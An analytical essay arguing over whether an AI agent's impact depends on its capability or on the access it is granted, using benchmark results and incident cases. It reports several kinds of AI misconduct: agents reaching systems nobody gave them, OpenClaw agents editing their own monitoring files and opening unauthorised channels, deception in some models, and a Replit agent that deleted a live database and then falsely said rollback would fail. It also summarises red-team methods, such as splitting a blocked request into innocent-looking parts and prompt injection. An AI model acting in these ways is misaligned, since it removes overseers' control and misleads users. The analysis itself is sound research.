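The two readings of efficacy correspond to different terms that Sharkey and colleagues introduced in January 2024. Efficacy as access corresponds roughly to available affordances, and efficacy as control over outcomes to contextual capabilities, which depend on both affordances and absolute capabilities.

Philosophers have long made a distinction about people's abilities much like the one between absolute and contextual capabilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) contrasts the generic claim that Jian can hit a home run with the specific claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. Taking away Jian's bat makes the specific claim false but not the generic one.

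In these terms, the objection that efficacy follows from capability once someone has granted access becomes the claim that contextual capabilities follow from absolute capabilities and affordances together. Everyone in the dispute can accept that claim, so the vocabulary removes a misunderstanding. Deciding which of these quantities to call "efficacy" still requires choosing a useful definition, and finding out how much each contributes to the differences between real agents requires measurements.

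Expected impact also depends on propensity, which neither affordances nor capabilities include. Sharkey and colleagues use the term for a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another. They point out that GPT-3.5 usually refused harmful requests, although it could fulfil them and did when users got round its safeguards. Two agents with identical contextual capabilities can therefore have different expected impacts. Contextual capabilities are also a set of possible behaviours, without their scale, so they don't distinguish an agent that can move a hundred dollars from one that can move a million unless someone adds the amounts.

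The line between capability and affordance is less firm than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompt as part of the system, so putting the manual for hacking software into the prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities. Giving the same system a web connection, through which it could find the same manual, changes its affordances. They also split scaffolds into prompts, which shape capabilities, and programs, which shape affordances. An assessor can follow these rules consistently, but another assessor could draw the boundary elsewhere and reach different conclusions about whether a system's capability or its access had changed.

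Capability and efficacy are also causally connected. Song and colleagues gave agents a web administration task that first required finding a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed to log in, as did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All of these agents started with the same website, but only GPT-4o with memory was competent enough to get into the administration panel, which was among its reachable capabilities in Sharkey and colleagues' terms.

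Sharkey and colleagues themselves expect absolute capabilities and affordances to become positively correlated in much more capable systems. Such systems are more attractive to thieves and may be better able to copy themselves out of the developer's control, and either event could give them affordances that no one intended. This correlation is consistent with calling the two orthogonal by definition.

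*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides access more finely, into deployment context (the intended use and its surroundings), affordances (the available means of affecting the world) and permissions (the authorisations to use those means). For a trading agent, the broker connection would be an affordance, the authorisation to place orders would be a permission, and the fact that the account holds someone's pension would be part of the deployment context. Stix and colleagues concentrate on these extrinsic factors because researchers still understand too little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. This is a practical reason to record access separately, however efficacy is defined.

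### How other schemes divide the same ground

The answer depends heavily on vocabulary, and other researchers have described agents without using the term efficacy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) describes them partly by directness of impact, the degree to which a system affects the world without a human in between. This overlaps with the distinction between a mediated environment and one where the agent acts directly. It doesn't measure the size of the effect or the skill behind it.

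Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), break "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution, none of which measures impact. Environmental complexity, which seems closest to efficacy, is the complexity of the environments in which a system can achieve its goal, so a complex environment that an agent can't handle doesn't count towards it. They treat impact as a consequence of agenticness, which they describe as an "impact multiplier", and list restricting an agent's action space among the safety practices. They also say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on a given task, which is hard to reconcile with defining components of it by what the system can achieve.

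*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which, unlike Sharkey and colleagues, counts actions such as business transactions as capabilities. Under this framework, allowing Claude to place orders would give it a new capability, while Sharkey and colleagues would say that its absolute capabilities hadn't changed. "Efficacy follows from capability" is therefore nearly true by definition if capability is defined as in the framework, but incomplete if it is defined as Sharkey and colleagues define it.

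In Lassiter and Bent's survey, the dimension closest to efficacy is environmental interaction, which combines an agent's understanding of its environment with its impact on that environment. Many of the measures they collect for it assess performance. One scores navigation by success and efficiency, so an agent that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away gets 0.5, and an agent that never arrives gets 0. Another gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing it and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. An agent that misused a payment tool at every opportunity would score −1, the lowest possible, even though its impact might have been very large.

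Two changes to a trading assistant show how the schemes differ. The first is that the customer lets the same model place orders, and the second is that a better model replaces the current one but has only the original permissions.

| Scheme and nearest term | Same model, new permission | Same permissions, better model |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy as they define it | Rises | Rises |
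| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy as they score it | Should rise | Probably stays the same |
| Sharkey and colleagues, available affordances | Rise | Stay the same |
| Sharkey and colleagues, contextual capabilities | Rise | Rise |
| Shavit and colleagues, environmental complexity | Rises only if the model can cope | Rises |
| *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, capabilities | Rise | Rise if the model can carry out new actions |
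| Lassiter and Bent, environmental interaction | Depends on the test | Rises |

A useful separate dimension should change when an agent's permissions change, but not when its model does. Only "available affordances" and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score appear to meet both conditions.

### The four profiles and the missing column

The published profiles allow a rough check of how closely efficacy follows the other dimensions, and they show how much the result depends on how efficacy is interpreted. The table gives the correlations first with AlphaGo at its published E.1, then at E.3, the score it would get if complete mastery of a simulated environment counted as comprehensive impact.

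| Correlation of efficacy with | AlphaGo at E.1 | AlphaGo at E.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Generality | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| Goal complexity | 0.94 | 0.43 |

With four cases, a correlation must reach 0.95 to be statistically significant, and none of the published correlations does. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with autonomy runs from about −0.84 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or almost anything in between.

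Raising just AlphaGo's efficacy score to reflect its skill makes efficacy and autonomy scores identical across the four systems. It also turns efficacy's correlation with generality negative and cuts its correlation with goal complexity by more than half. The latter falls because AlphaGo plays one game extremely well but pursues a single unified goal, so it rates only GC.2. Goal complexity is therefore a poor substitute for capability in narrow systems, and the 0.94 correlation is weak evidence about whether efficacy follows from capability.

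A more practical problem is that the matrix has no column for direct action on live digital systems, which makes the trading agent and many others hard to score. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists thirteen capabilities of agentic systems, including running code, changing files, publishing official statements and making payments, and none of them is the ability to move a physical object.

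Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect other people. By those criteria, a live brokerage account resembles a physical environment more than a simulated one, even though no physical object moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude 3.5 Sonnet as working mainly in a mediated environment, although it can also act more directly.

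For the trading assistant, the gap could keep the efficacy score from recording a change that it should. Suppose an assessor gives the assistant intermediate impact both before and after it gets permission to place orders. As an adviser, it works through a human and scores E.3. Once it can trade, it scores E.3 again if the assessor files it under "mediated" for lack of a better category, but E.4 if the assessor files it under "physical". With a separate digital column, perhaps graded by how hard the agent's changes are to undo, the assessor wouldn't have to choose between the two.

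## Does capability decide what an agent achieves with the access it has?

One objection is that efficacy follows from capability, because a permission has no effect until an agent uses it. If two agents have the same access, the more capable one should therefore have more impact. Access may also matter less and less, because many deployments give their agents similar tools, such as a web browser, email and somewhere to run code. In that case, an assessor who knew an agent's model would know nearly everything about its likely effects.

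Efficacy has to mean expected impact here, because if it meant access, agents with the same access would have the same efficacy by definition. Using expected impact, researchers can test the argument by giving several models the same access and comparing what they achieve.

### The same business run by different models

Andon Labs gives AI agents simulated and real businesses to run. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, every model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The score is the bank balance at the end. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders from them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model can't pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge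 or try to swap the goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average, usually over five or six runs.

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
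| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $3,887 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

All of these models had the same tools and started with $500. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, while Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its money. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling or looking for better suppliers.

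*Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year. An assessor measuring efficacy as access would use roughly this number for every model, because it describes what a competent professional could do with the same tools. Efficacy as expected impact is instead each model's own balance, and even GPT-6 Astra reached only about a quarter of the human figure.

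Every model's balance is far below $63,000, so skill is the scarcer factor for all of them, and under the bottleneck model, better AI models should keep earning more. If models ever approach the most that one machine can earn, further improvements should have little effect on the balance.

These results are good evidence that capability matters, but they can't show that access is redundant, because the test gave every agent the same access. This reply would be much weaker if nearly all deployed agents also had the same access. Access would still be a separate property, but it would explain almost none of the differences between agents, and an assessor could mostly ignore it.

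The same model with the same access can get very different results from one run to the next. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the paper on the original version of the test, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and models rarely recovered from the worst of these. Expected impact is therefore an average over outcomes that may differ a lot, and five runs is a small sample for estimating it.

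### Newer models that earned less

Andon Labs fits a line through the record-setting models on its leaderboard and finds that the best score has risen by $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95 (an R² of 1 would mean that every point lay on the line). But a line through record-setting models is bound to rise, because it leaves out every model that scored lower than an older one.

Some of the models left out fit poorly with the claim that capability decides impact. Each newer Grok model in the table earned more than the one before, and GPT-6 Sol earned half as much again as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. Petersson (2026) said in the talk *Vending-Bench* that the result so surprised the team that they first suspected a fault in their benchmark. Opus 5.5 later earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but that gap may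 be due to chance, because Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's average.

The results of Anthropic's Fable models are harder to explain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as not more capable overall than Fable 5. Yet Opus 5 is third in the table, while in Petersson's results Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, which averages only $7,524. In November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Fable 5.2 had come 12th. By then Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both of those models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

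The low scores have several possible explanations. Petersson linked the drop in Opus 4.8's earnings to Anthropic's decision to remove training meant to develop business skills. That would be a loss of capability in one area rather than overall. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. This might matter when suppliers are dishonest. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changed only the suspected cause.

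Fable 5.2's result may reflect propensity more than capability. According to 新智元, it remembered the benchmark's paper and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. If the suspicion made it cautious, Fable 5.2 could have earned more, and neither its capability nor its access explains the shortfall. But 新智元's report doesn't establish that link, and a model might order too little because it is bad at business.

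Honesty is another propensity that could reduce an agent's profits. Andon Labs found deception in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but none in the less profitable Opus 4.8. However, it also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score of all, never lied.

Judging by the Fable models' results, general measures of capability seem to be only a rough guide to what a model will earn on Vending-Bench. One could reasonably object that the relevant capability is skill at running a vending business, not average performance on benchmarks. But the most direct measure of that skill is how much a model earns on Vending-Bench, so the claim that capability decides impact would be nearly true by definition. A fair test has to measure capability separately from earnings.

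### A robot and a computer network

Capability can greatly affect an agent's average performance and still make no difference on a particular task. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a test from November 2026 in which the company Artificial Analysis had nine models control the same simulated humanoid robot. Average scores over ten household and industrial tasks ranged from 29.1 out of 100 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 71.0 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But all nine models got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

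In the warehouse, even the weakest model was good enough, so a more capable one would not have achieved more. It is less clear what limited the models with the laundry. They had trouble grasping objects, and whenever they managed to move a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. A much better model might learn to use the fingers. But the hands and their controls might be unsuitable for the job, in which case the limit would come from access and a better model would not remove it.

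Claude Fable 5.2 came second in this test with 57.5, but only 12th at running a vending machine. This makes it harder to treat capability as a single quantity that determines an agent's impact in every setting.

When a task has little effect unless the agent finishes it, a small gain in skill can have a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs a 32-step exercise on a simulated network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May that a later saved version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10.

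If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing 3 times in 10 would require 96.3% reliability on each step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. An increase of about two percentage points in reliability per step would double the number of completed exercises, as in the earlier example of the 20-step money transfer. But with only ten attempts each, the results are weak evidence of a real difference between the two versions. If both had a 45% chance of finishing, their results would still differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time.

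### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend is a real deployment in which both the model and its tools changed. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic reported that the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

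In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It expanded to more locations and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. But the agent also gained a customer database, better web search and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a second AI agent acted as its chief executive. As IntuitionLabs points out, the model, instructions, tools and roles changed together, so comparing the two phases can't show which change caused the improvement.

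Some of the individual improvements are easier to explain than the profits as a whole. Sonnet 3.7 had sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without first checking their cost. The new procedure addressed that mistake directly, and Anthropic considered such procedures among its most useful changes. They probably explain most of this improvement, although a better model might have checked the cost without being told to.

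Other early mistakes had little to do with tools. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The agent had the access it needed to look up the price and order the drinks, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. A better model would be the obvious fix, but clearer instructions might also have worked.

The AI chief executive is harder to judge because discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A similar arrangement failed in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where one agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

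The published comparison from Project Vend does not include the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old tools. The improvement could therefore have come mostly from the model, mostly from the tools, or from the two together, if neither would have helped much alone.

Better tools can produce gains of this size without a new model. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra had to use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version.

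Andon Labs came closer to changing only the model at a café in Stockholm. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 there, before fixed costs. Results improved modestly after Andon Labs put GPT-5.5 in charge. Gemini had ordered too much stock and was easy to fool. It told a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to get a barista to apply it. GPT-5.5 appeared much harder to manipulate, a difference one would expect to come from the model. But Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its launch, and Petersson warned that the different conditions make the two models hard to compare.

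### Access that agents obtain for themselves

In all these comparisons, the deployer sets the agent's access. If capable agents can expand their own access, then access is partly a result of capability, and the case against treating efficacy as a separate dimension is stronger.

An agent in Vending-Bench can expand its own access to a limited extent, because the benchmark fixes only the access it starts with. Money is a form of access, and an agent that makes a profit in January can place larger orders in February. Petersson's 2025 paper presents the benchmark partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

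Suppose, for simplicity, that each agent invests its whole balance every week and earns a constant return. GPT-6 Astra's final balance would then correspond to a return of 6.8% a week, and Grok 4.6's to 5.7%. Now suppose the deployer lets each agent invest at most $500 at a time.

| | 6.8% a week | 5.7% a week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reinvests everything | $15,515 | $9,047 | $6,468 |
| Agent invests at most $500 | $2,276 | $1,989 | $287 |

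The difference in skill is the same in both rows, but the limit removes about 96% of its effect. A real vending machine business wouldn't grow at a constant rate all year, because the machine can hold only so much stock, so such a limit would have a smaller effect in practice. Still, the example illustrates how capability matters more when an agent can use its gains to get more access, and how a limit can prevent most of that increase.

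Agents can also extend their access by getting people to do physical work for them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents make all the business decisions but rely on people for the physical work. Andon Labs may restock a machine for a fee when its agent asks. Later, the agents in charge of the company's San Francisco store and Stockholm café advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired staff. Petersson's early view was that these businesses were generally doing poorly, so an agent may need less skill to obtain access than to use it well.

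A capable agent might also manipulate people into granting it more access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could do this, but their warning isn't evidence that it has happened. They also expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give more advanced systems broader access willingly. Access would then rise with capability without any agent persuading or deceiving anyone, but deployers would still be making the decision and could decide differently.

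In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents under test had reached systems that nobody had given them access to. This is good evidence that agents gaining access they weren't given is a real problem, but weaker evidence that access increases with capability, because METR investigated one incident and did not compare strong and weak models. Song and colleagues' web administration task, in which only GPT-4o with a memory logged in, is a more direct comparison, although finding the password was part of the assignment.

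An assessor can deal with part of this problem by recording granted access and obtained access separately. The permissions that a deployer grants at the start don't depend on the model's skill. Anything the agent gains later counts as obtained access, which depends on the agent's capability and propensities as well as the opportunities around it. For example, an agent that talks an employee into giving it a password increases only its obtained access.

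The access an agent was granted is hard to separate from the access it obtained when a deployment allows the agent to build its own tools. Lahiri (2026), in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, examines OpenClaw, an open-source platform that stores an agent's tool descriptions and monitoring instructions in plain text files. The agent can edit these files, write and run programs, and install software. Lahiri describes agents creating new communication channels without anyone's authorisation, but presents these as illustrative cases, not systematic evidence. If an agent opens a channel using a program it was free to write, the deployer granted the ability to write the program but may never have considered the channel. One assessor could reasonably classify the channel as granted and another as obtained.

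The access reading of efficacy can avoid this problem by scoring what a competent professional could do with the agent's permissions. A professional who could edit those files could also open new channels, so the channels count towards the agent's access even if the agent never opens them. A more skilled model in the same deployment would get the same score. However, the score would understate what an agent could reach if the agent were better than the professional at finding ways to extend its access. Raising the standard to match the agent would make the score depend on the agent's capability again.

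A limit caps an agent's impact as long as it holds. If a broker's own systems reject every order above $500, a better model can choose better trades but can't place larger orders. But whether a limit holds can depend on the agent's capability. If an employee can raise the limit on request, a more capable agent may be better at persuading them to do it. If the limit is written in a file the agent can edit, it holds only as long as the agent chooses not to change it.

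Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a more general version of this difficulty as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control. They write the gap as capability minus control, but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They also treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions, and reject a universal formula that multiplies them together because their importance varies between routes to harm. The product model has a related weakness here because it treats access as a fixed input, which is inaccurate once an agent can change its own access.

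The reply therefore works best for limits that someone has tested against a model at least as capable as the one in use. If a deployer upgrades the model without changing its permissions, a limit that stopped the old model may not stop the new one.

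## Can access change an agent's impact while the model stays the same?

Vending-Bench gives different models the same access. The opposite comparison is to put one model in different surroundings and see whether its efficacy, meaning its expected impact, changes.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect one model's profile to vary greatly with its environment and tools. They think safety rules that ignored this would burden low-impact systems unnecessarily or leave high-impact ones with too few safeguards. They argue for the claim but don't test it. Two releases from September 2026 come closer to testing it, although neither changes only the agent's access.

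### One model, two releases

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

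Any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to look for flaws in the company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. The company can benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't direct that skill at someone else's system.

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard works in two stages. A probe checks the model's internal activations for signs of a cyber-related request, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders, but not compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching those more often an attacker's technique.

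Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against Firefox 147 with the model's safeguards off and some of the browser's defences left out. The model wrote a fully working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic doesn't report a separate score for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers fired consistently in every cyber capability test, which made its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, wrote 131 exploits. If Opus 4.8 does no better than Opus 5, a vetted user of Mythos 5.1 could get at least 114 more exploits from 250 attempts than a member of the public using Fable 5.1, although both products are built on the same weights.

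This is good evidence that knowing an agent's model isn't enough to predict its impact. But the model doesn't always stay the same, because Opus 4.8 takes over whenever the classifier fires. A safeguard that refused the request instead would make a cleaner comparison, and the gap in cyber impact would presumably be even larger.

Switching models, a safeguard against deliberate misuse, may also have made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker tried to hijack coding agents by prompt injection. Without extra protection, 57% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all of them through requests that the classifier had sent to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. However, the two sets of requests may have differed in difficulty, because the classifier decided which model got each request.

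### Is a safeguard a limit on access?

Fable's classifier works much like a permission. Anthropic can lift it for a vetted customer without changing the model's weights, and can also adjust it for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions after the September update. Sharkey and colleagues count the programs around a model as affordances, so their rule would also treat the classifier as part of access.

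However, an ordinary customer can't remove the classifier. An assessor who tests Fable 5.1 as a finished product will find it worse at cyberattacks, and could reasonably call this a lack of capability. The answer depends on what the assessor counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the model and its tools, Fable and Mythos are equally capable but have different access. If the agent is the whole product, including the classifier, they differ in capability, and comparing them no longer shows that access matters separately from capability.

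Other safeguards change the model's own behaviour. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's plans to make an earlier model, Fable 5, less effective at some AI development work. The methods included modified prompts, small amounts of fine-tuning and steering vectors, which push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. The user would not see these changes, and no other model would take over. These safeguards lower the model's capability, because it does worse even when it has every tool it needs.

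A workable rule is to count a safeguard as a limit on access if it blocks something the model would otherwise have done, as Fable's cyber classifier does. If it makes the model worse at the task, as a steering vector that weakens research skills does, it reduces capability. If it makes the model less inclined to try, as refusal training does, it changes propensity.

A classifier that limits access may still let users draw on some of the model's skill. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical parts. The impact a Fable user can have therefore depends partly on their skill and on what other models are available.

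### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results, published on the same day in September 2026, for the same model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

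| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these scores come from different effort settings. Switching from Standard to the Provider Adapter added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Changing the effort setting moved scores by up to 45 points under Standard but only about 3 under the Provider Adapter, where they were already near 100%. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

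The reason probably involves memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

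These results show that a model's harness can matter a great deal, but they are weaker evidence about access, because Astra had the same moves in the same games under both harnesses. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gave it more access by letting it run its own code. Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and programs for tracking the state of a game. ARC Prize attributes performance in that setting to the model and its tools together.

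Astra's two scores also make it hard to hold capability fixed. The definition of model capability assumes suitable tools, but people disagree about which harness is suitable. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. Both choices are reasonable, but Astra looks far more capable under one than under the other, even though the weights are the same.

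Every balance on the Vending-Bench leaderboard comes from a model working inside a particular scaffold, and a model that suits the scaffold badly will look less capable than it is. Differences between models' scores therefore partly reflect their surroundings. An assessor who varies the surroundings to test their effect can also change the model's measured capability.

Confusing a change of model with a change of harness can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Of that 92-point gap, 55 points separate the two models under the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter. TNW's title therefore overstates the harness's role, since the better model accounts for more than half of the gap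 by this count. Moving Sol to the adapter first could give a different split.

### A large impact with little skill

A system with very little capability can have a large impact, so efficacy doesn't simply follow capability. In August 2012, SMARS, the software that automatically routed the American broker Knight Capital's share orders to the market, malfunctioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that SMARS sent out millions of orders over 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. This resulted in more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million.

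UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* traces the loss to a known coding defect, which left the firm's router, SMARS, unable to recognise when it had filled an order. SMARS was ordinary software, not a modern AI agent. It had one narrow skill, sending valid orders very quickly, and it wouldn't have done such harm if the market had rejected those orders. But beyond that low threshold, more intelligence wouldn't have increased the loss, and the ability to tell when an order was filled would have prevented it.

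Knight had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm had not connected it to order entry. Nothing automatically stopped the trading when Knight passed its capital limits. The SEC also found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. If the loss grew evenly, a control that cut off the router after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million, even with the same faulty code.

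In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using the agent to build software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback to an earlier version wouldn't work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. The damage was therefore smaller than it first appeared, but it could have been permanent if he had believed the agent.

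Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He announced an automatic separation between the development and live databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit what the agent can reach or make its actions easier to undo, and none requires a better model. With separate databases, the same mistaken command would destroy only test data.

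In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) explains such deletions the same way. The agents had tools for irreversible actions, and Stein argues that these tools determine whether a model's tendency to misbehave turns into harm. An agent that can only reason could deceive its user, but it couldn't delete anything itself. Stein also estimates that tools for directly changing things rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, which don't measure how often agents call the tools.

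The Knight and Replit cases show that a system can do a lot of damage with little skill, or through one bad mistake. But people know about these cases because something went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### Intended and accidental impact

Both cases suggest that destroying or disrupting something often takes only access, because many different actions will do it. Reaching a difficult goal takes skill, because only a few of an agent's possible actions lead there. A coding agent has to get many details right to build a working application, but it can delete the application's data with one wrong command.

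More capable agents may, however, make fewer such errors, in which case capability lowers an agent's accidental impact while raising its intended impact. In the earlier example of a 20-step money transfer, the weak model makes an error on 10% of steps and the strong one on 1%. Suppose that every error ruins the transfer and one in 50 also destroys all the money within reach. The strong model then completes the transfer more often, and its chance of destroying the money over 20 steps is 0.4%, compared with 3.9% for the weak one.

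| Money within reach | Model | Expected sum moved as intended | Expected sum destroyed by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Weak | $122 | $39 |
| $1,000 | Strong | $818 | $4 |
| $100,000 | Weak | $12,158 | $3,925 |
| $100,000 | Strong | $81,791 | $399 |

Replacing the weak model with the strong one raises the intended impact but cuts the accidental impact to about a tenth. More access multiplies both impacts by 100. So even if the reply is entirely correct, capability and access affect impact differently, and an assessor needs to know both.

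The reply is less reassuring if people trust better models with more money or work. The strong model's expected loss with $100,000 is ten times the weak model's with $1,000, even though the strong model makes a tenth as many errors per step. If the strong model handled ten transfers instead of one, its chance of at least one accident would be 3.9%, the same as the weak model's in a single transfer.

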